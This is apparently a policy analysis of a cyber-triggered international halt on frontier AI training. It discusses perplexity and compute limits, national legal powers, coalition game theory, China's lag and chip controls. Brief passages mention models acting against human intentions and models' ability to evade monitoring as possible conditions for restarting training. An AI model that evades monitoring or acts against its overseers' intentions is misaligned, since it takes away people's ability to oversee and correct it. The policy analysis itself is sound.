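In late 2026 two developers reopened the question of a common limit, this time with a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

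loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Pachocki suggests that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

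Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but objected that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it learns to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

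Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss figures look worse without making the model less capable. A limit that covered only pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

Two other analyses support parts of his case. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore predicts ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be worth having, though worse than other ways of slowing development. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, general ability rose 52 per cent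 as fast as among the best such models overall. If the most advanced closed models behave the same way, which he says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan was designing a cyber trigger, and loss would be a poor one because it doesn't measure hacking. Its one advantage over AISI's ranges is that developers know it at the end of pretraining, before a model has learned most of its practical skills. Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong the model will be. Governments could use loss to decide which unfinished models AISI should test first, and use the hacking tests to decide whether training stops.

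### What stops, and when it starts again

Kaplan's objection also applies to the definition of training. If a halt covered only pretraining, companies would put their computing power into reinforcement learning, and models' hacking skill might grow just as fast. A limit on the total computing power used to train a model across both stages would close that loophole. It would also be easier to check than a limit on particular methods, because large training runs need large data centres.

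The Pall Mall Process has no experience of this kind of checking. The British government has said it will support the emerging field of AI verification, which tests claims about how a developer built and assessed a system, and the Cabinet Office promised details in the coming months. That work could eventually help inspectors confirm that a data centre is running existing models and not training a new one.

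The conditions for resuming have received the least attention. A model doesn't lose its hacking skills during a halt, so waiting for its test score to fall would make the halt permanent. The conditions would have to concern the model's surroundings. Governments might require that software makers patch the flaws existing models have found, or that the model fail against a simulated network with active defenders, which AISI plans to build. Pachocki's milestone for monitoring AI behaviour is another candidate. Kaplan would also track how well models can evade monitoring. All of these conditions are open to dispute, and developers would press for the easiest one.

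### Whether any government can order a halt

No government appears to have a law written to stop AI training because of a model's hacking ability.

The European Union comes closest with its AI Act, which has special rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose such risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, require developers to reduce serious risks, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, and fine companies that refuse. But the Act largely exempts research and development on models that have not reached the market, so using it to stop a training run would be legally doubtful, especially if the run were in the United States.

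In the United States, no federal statute gives an agency a general power to halt AI training. A president could try emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, but no court has ruled on using either in this way. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state stop their work.

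China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service it offers to the public. The Chinese government could probably also stop a training run informally, but foreign governments would have trouble confirming that the run had stopped.

Britain has experience testing AI systems, but it can only ask developers to halt. In October 2026 Narayan told AI companies not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks". He promised to legislate where necessary, but the measures he announced concern cyber defence, incident reporting and emergency response. If the endorsing states agreed on a halt tomorrow, most would have to rely on voluntary compliance until their parliaments acted. An American developer that refused to comply could probably challenge an emergency order in court and might continue training during the case.

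## Whether a coalition of like-minded states could carry the halt

American companies have developed every model at the frontier of general ability since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The United States has endorsed the Code, so a halt agreed among the endorsing states could cover all the leading developers if the US government found a way to enforce it. But Chinese developers, who are only months behind, could continue training.

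### Why only four of twenty states join

Economists have a standard model of agreements that no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) used it to study pollution treaties. *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad 2014) describes a simple version in which all states are alike and every extra cut in pollution is worth the same.

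Each state first decides whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides alone. Restraint costs a state c and brings a benefit of b to every state, including those that do nothing. If k states restrain themselves, the payoffs are:

- kb − c for a state that restrains itself
- kb for a state that does not

No state acts alone if b is smaller than c. A group of k members finds restraint worthwhile only if kb is at least c, and the stable coalition is the smallest group that meets this condition.

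Suppose there are 20 states, c is 10 and b is 3. In a coalition of three, each member would gain 9 from their joint restraint and lose 10, so the three would not restrain themselves. In a coalition of four, each member would gain 12 and lose 10, for a net gain of 2, while each of the other 16 states would gain 12 and lose nothing. The total net gain would be 4 × 2 + 16 × 12 = 200. If all 20 states restrained themselves, each would gain 60 − 10 = 50, for a total of 1,000.

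None of the four wants to leave. If one left, the remaining three would give up too, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join either, because it would get 15 − 10 = 5 as a fifth member and already gets 12 by staying outside.

Coalitions are smallest when cooperation would be worth most. The table keeps c at 10 and changes only b.

| Benefit to each state (b) | States that join | Total gain | Gain if all 20 join | Share achieved |
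|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 34 | 40 | 85 per cent |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 1,000 | 20 per cent |
| 6 | 2 | 220 | 2,200 | 10 per cent |

When restraint is very valuable, a couple of states find it worthwhile by themselves and the rest can leave it to them.

Real agreements are usually larger than this. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* gives an average of 25 countries for environmental agreements. Karp and Simon's *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (2012) argues that economists reached the small-coalition result from particular examples and that it doesn't hold generally. States that deal with one another for years can also punish a defector later, although Kolstad notes that doing so is often against their own interest.

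Harstad offers another explanation. If an important country stays out, the others may sign only a short-term agreement and wait for it to come back. Members then invest less in clean technology, because a country with more of it will have to promise deeper cuts in the next round. The country that stayed out suffers from the extra pollution, so it has a reason to join. A halt on AI training has no obvious equivalent of that investment, but members could still agree only to short halts until a missing state joined.

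### When one outsider can undo the halt

In the pollution example, four states that cut their emissions do some good whatever the other 16 do. A halt on AI training by the same number of states might do no good, because one developer elsewhere can still produce the dangerous model.

Suppose only two of the 20 states have developers able to train the model. Each of the two loses 10 by stopping, and each of the 20 gains 60 if nobody trains the model. If both stop, each has a net gain of 50. If only one stops, it loses 10 and nobody gains anything. The other 18 states have no such developers, so their support for the halt has no direct effect.

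The free-rider problem is milder here than with pollution, because the benefit disappears if either capable state continues. Each might still prefer to be the only country with the model, and each has to worry that the other will cheat. Suppose that a state loses a further 200 if it stops while its rival trains in secret and gains a military or commercial lead. If q is the chance that the rival is cheating, the expected gain from stopping is:

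60(1 − q) − 10 − 200q = 50 − 260q

If the alternative has a payoff of zero, stopping is worthwhile only when q is below about 19 per cent. Without the extra loss of 200, the limit would be about 83 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a halt between rivals needs much better verification than a pollution treaty between states that merely tempt one another to do less.

### How much time a halt without China would buy

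A halt that leaves out a slower developer can still buy time. Suppose the leading developers would reach a dangerous capability at time T, and the best outsider would reach it L months later. If all the leaders stop for H months, the capability first appears at:

T + the smaller of H and L

The leaders can therefore gain at most L months, however long they stop, if the outsider keeps its current pace. The outsider might go faster, for instance by hiring researchers from the companies that have stopped or by stealing their models.

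Several groups have estimated China's lag. Epoch AI and the American government's testing institute, CAISI, compare models across many abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover the hacking skill of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

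| Source | Models behind the frontier | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag, but the lag varies. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of 2025, so the gap in hacking skill narrowed in the first half of 2026. It may have widened since. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls on chips.

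The estimate also depends on the test. The Chinese model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, completed AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to complete it. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, about as far as an Anthropic model from February. In a harder test that NIST reported, it gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an even wider range, reporting that most assessments have China either already matching the American models of spring 2026 or doing so in slightly less than a year.

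A delay of seven months could still be useful if defenders spent it patching software, but for cyber capability there is a complication.

Suppose that, without a halt, an American company would reach the dangerous capability in January and give the model only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A Chinese company would publish an equally capable open-weight model in August. If only the American company stops, nobody has the capability until August, when defenders and attackers get it on the same day. The halt prevents anyone from stealing or misusing the American model during those seven months, but it also takes away the defenders' head start, which AISI considers one of the main reasons the gap matters.

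The August date might slip if Chinese developers depend on American models. In a joint report, the chairmen of two US House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). If they are right, an American halt would eventually slow China too, and the delay could exceed seven months. However, the chairmen are arguing for tougher competition with China, and Chinese developers could continue to learn from American models already on sale.

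Open-weight models also limit what any later agreement could undo. AISI notes that a developer can never withdraw a model's weights once they are published, and that users can strip out the safeguards. These models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model gets less far. The House chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A halt on training would leave those copies running, so it would also need a rule against publishing the weights of any model near the threshold.

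China's participation would greatly lengthen the delay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They expect the next closest developer to need a couple of years if both countries stopped. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt. Their second figure is rough, and the delay could shrink quickly if developers in other countries started from a downloadable Chinese model. But even one year would be longer than almost any estimate of the delay the endorsing states could achieve without China.

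### Which states control the inputs

Training a frontier model requires an expert developer and a great many advanced chips, and a handful of places supply most of both. The table compares those places with the governments listed in *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*.

| Input | Main endorsing states | Main places outside the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at or near the frontier | United States | China |
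| Large data centres for AI | United States | China; the Gulf states are building more |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | Smaller shares in the United States and South Korea | Taiwan; China for its own market |
| High-speed memory for those chips | South Korea, United States | China, at an earlier stage |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | Netherlands | None |
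| Other chip-making equipment and materials | Japan, United States, Germany | China, mostly for its own market |

The endorsing states' greatest strength is in chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which factories need to produce the best chips efficiently. The most serious gaps in membership are China, which has the closest rival developers, and Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips.

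Taiwan would be hard to add to a list of states because most of the Code's supporters do not recognise it as one, and including it would probably end any chance that China would join. But its government could write the same rules into its own export law without being listed. American controls already cover many chips that TSMC makes with American technology.

Frontier AI training depends on many thousands of chips, which a few governments can restrict and inspectors can physically look for. Spyware requires nothing comparable, since engineers can write it on ordinary computers in almost any country. A small group of states therefore has much more leverage over AI training than over hacking tools.

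However, that leverage comes from perhaps five governments, and most of the 27 endorsing states add little to it. It also cannot stop China outright, because Chinese companies already own many advanced chips and Huawei makes others. Although the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months.

Better algorithms also weaken the controls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If chip controls left a Chinese developer with a tenth of the computing power it needed to match an American model, it could make up the shortfall in about 2.1 years by keeping up with the improvement in algorithms (3^2.1 ≈ 10).

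Chip controls would therefore be more useful for lengthening a halt than for replacing an agreement with China. If they raised L, the outsider's lag, from seven months to the nine that Ahmed reports as possible, a halt by the endorsing states could last up to two months longer.

### Who signs what

The United States and China have both supported international texts on AI, but often different ones.

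| Text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Pall Mall Code, April 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Military AI summit (REAIM), 2026 | No | No | Yes |

The REAIM list is the most discouraging for a halt because it lacks the United States and China, the two governments with the most to restrain. The Spanish Foreign Ministry names 45 endorsing governments, including 20 of the 27 that support the Code. Many are medium-sized powers, such as Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain. The Code has the advantage of American endorsement, although the Code asked very little of American AI companies.

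The Seoul statement shows that membership can change with the subject. Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates supported it but have not endorsed the Pall Mall Code. A coalition for a halt would not have to start from the Pall Mall list, and governments that avoid discussing spyware might be willing to discuss AI.

The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile begun to talk directly. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the dialogue would cover risks as well as benefits, and that the two countries would also set up a channel for AI incidents. The leaders also agreed to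 say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, eight days after governments adopted the Pall Mall Guidelines. The US had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*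 (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

None of this limits training. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, and keeping a human involved in military decisions does not restrict how capable a model may be. But the meetings show that China will discuss AI risk with the United States at the highest level, so its absence from the Pall Mall Process does not mean it would refuse every agreement. The incident channel could also help with a halt, because either government would need a quick way to tell the other that a model had crossed the agreed threshold.

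### The case for starting without China

The best reason to begin with like-minded states is that they can prepare quickly. For example, AISI and CAISI published joint results on Kimi K3 one week after its release. These states could agree on common tests, rehearse the procedure for declaring that a model had crossed the threshold, and draft the laws that most of them lack. If China later agreed to a halt, they could build on that work.

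A small group could also cover the current frontier by itself, because the leading developers are American. It would then be asking China to stop after having stopped itself, which is more persuasive than asking while still racing. The group could leave its text open to others, as the Pall Mall hosts have done.

The most obvious objection to stopping alone is that American companies would lose sales and the United States would give up its lead while China caught up. According to CSIS, the Trump administration believes that faster progress is essential for beating China in an existential competition. CSIS adds that nobody has substantiated this view and that even some large technology companies do not share it. But the administration would have to agree to any American halt, and it is unlikely to accept one that openly exempts China.

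An exit clause would let the coalition restart development and would reassure Washington, but it would also make the halt very short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement that includes China. If the endorsing states used the same rule without China, and Chinese developers were seven months behind, the states would have to give notice within three months of halting to restart before those developers caught up.

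Verification is a problem even among like-minded states. In a halt by the endorsing states, the American government would mostly be checking its own companies, and the other members would have to take its word or ask for access to American data centres. The small group would be a good place to practise, because British or Japanese inspectors who visited an American data centre would find out what kind of access works. But China would still want its own inspectors, and it might not trust methods designed by American allies.

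Excluding China could make it harder to bring in later. If 27 mostly European governments finish the text before inviting China, Chinese officials will see it as a rule others wrote to slow China down, especially if it arrives with tighter chip controls. The hosts could reduce this risk by leaving the threshold, the choice of testers and the inspection rules open to negotiation, but the small group would then lose some of the speed that justified it.

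The case for starting early is convincing for the preparation but much weaker for the halt itself. Shared tests, draft laws and trial inspections require little sacrifice and stay useful even if China never joins. Stopping training requires a large sacrifice to gain perhaps seven months, and it may mean that attackers and defenders get the first dangerous open-weight model at the same time.

### What published treaty proposals require

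Existing proposals for a halt generally assume that China takes part. Scher and colleagues put the United States and China on an executive council that governs the agreement and can later admit other powerful states. Any country could join the agreement, but only a few could change its rules. They think a coalition led by these two would bring in nearly all other governments by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions.

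The proposed halt would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, regardless of how a model performs on hacking tests, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Members would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms. They would begin by controlling exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out, and could escalate if a country continued.

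The plan is far more intrusive than anything in the Pall Mall texts, and it says the political will for it does not yet exist. It proposes a staged approach, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. The endorsing states could contribute to those first stages if the United States and China were both involved before any halt took effect.

Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China sign an agreement setting an upper limit on training. That group would include Canada and Norway, which have not endorsed the Code. Without Japan and South Korea, it would be weaker on memory and chip-making equipment. Finke expects members to press other states to sign. The agreement would begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

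He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months, so members who saw building begin could give notice and be free to respond by the time the centre opened. A longer notice period would make the halt more dependable but leave members exposed if an outsider moved quickly.

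Finke also lists earlier schemes, including one proposed in 2023 by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, AI developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer and the others would all pause related work. This is closer to a cyber-triggered halt than a fixed limit on computing power is. In the scheme's simplest form, companies take part voluntarily, so it has the same weakness as a halt by willing states.

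### Ways to bring China in

One solution is a commitment that takes effect only when named states have joined. A government could then sign early without having to stop alone. In the two-state example, this removes the outcome in which one state loses 10 and gets nothing. States could still train in secret, so the parties would also have to make working verification a condition.

This design lets any named state block the agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and 30 years later it still has not. The United States and China are among those that signed but never ratified it. A halt could use a much shorter list, perhaps only those two, and a non-binding version would not need ratification. Drafters could also define the required states by their share of computing capacity, which would keep the list up to date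 but invite disputes over secret data centres.

Harstad's work gives another reason to name the required members in advance. In his model, both small and large coalitions can be stable, and likely members may be able to steer everyone towards a large one by announcing a target size. A government that thinks everyone else expects a token agreement will prepare for one. A public list of required members would at least make the intended size clear.

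Governments could instead pair a small group of states with a separate agreement between the United States and China. The two powers would decide on the threshold and the halt. Britain could offer AISI's tests, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could report where advanced equipment and memory go. The other endorsing states could adopt the same rules at home so that developers would have fewer places to move. This arrangement fits the evidence on which states sign which agreements better than a single long list of signatories does, because it does not require China to join a British and French process.

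The halt would depend heavily on relations between two governments that compete over trade and military power, as the timing of the chip restrictions before the Shenzhen meeting shows. The smaller states would have little say in a rule that affected their companies, but they could refuse to help with testing or supply data. The Netherlands in particular would have something valuable to withhold.

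A third approach is to attach conditions to purchases or to chips. Governments could refuse to buy AI services from any developer that kept training during a halt. This would be weaker than the same policy for spyware, because AI companies also sell to businesses and consumers worldwide. It would have little effect on a Chinese developer with few Western government contracts.

Conditions on chips would be much stronger. The United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to data centres that accept monitoring, and apply the same rule to American buyers. Finke describes a more ambitious version in which governments hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that one government can stop development by withholding its key. The technology for this is not yet ready, and existing chips would have no such lock.

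China might accept monitoring in return for chips it cannot buy now. The offer would have to be generous, since Chinese officials know that Washington could cut off supplies again and that every purchase delays their own chip industry. Winning support in the United States would also be difficult, because the extra chips would leave China less far behind if the agreement collapsed. Sellers could limit that risk by delivering the chips in small batches and stopping if China refused to admit inspectors.
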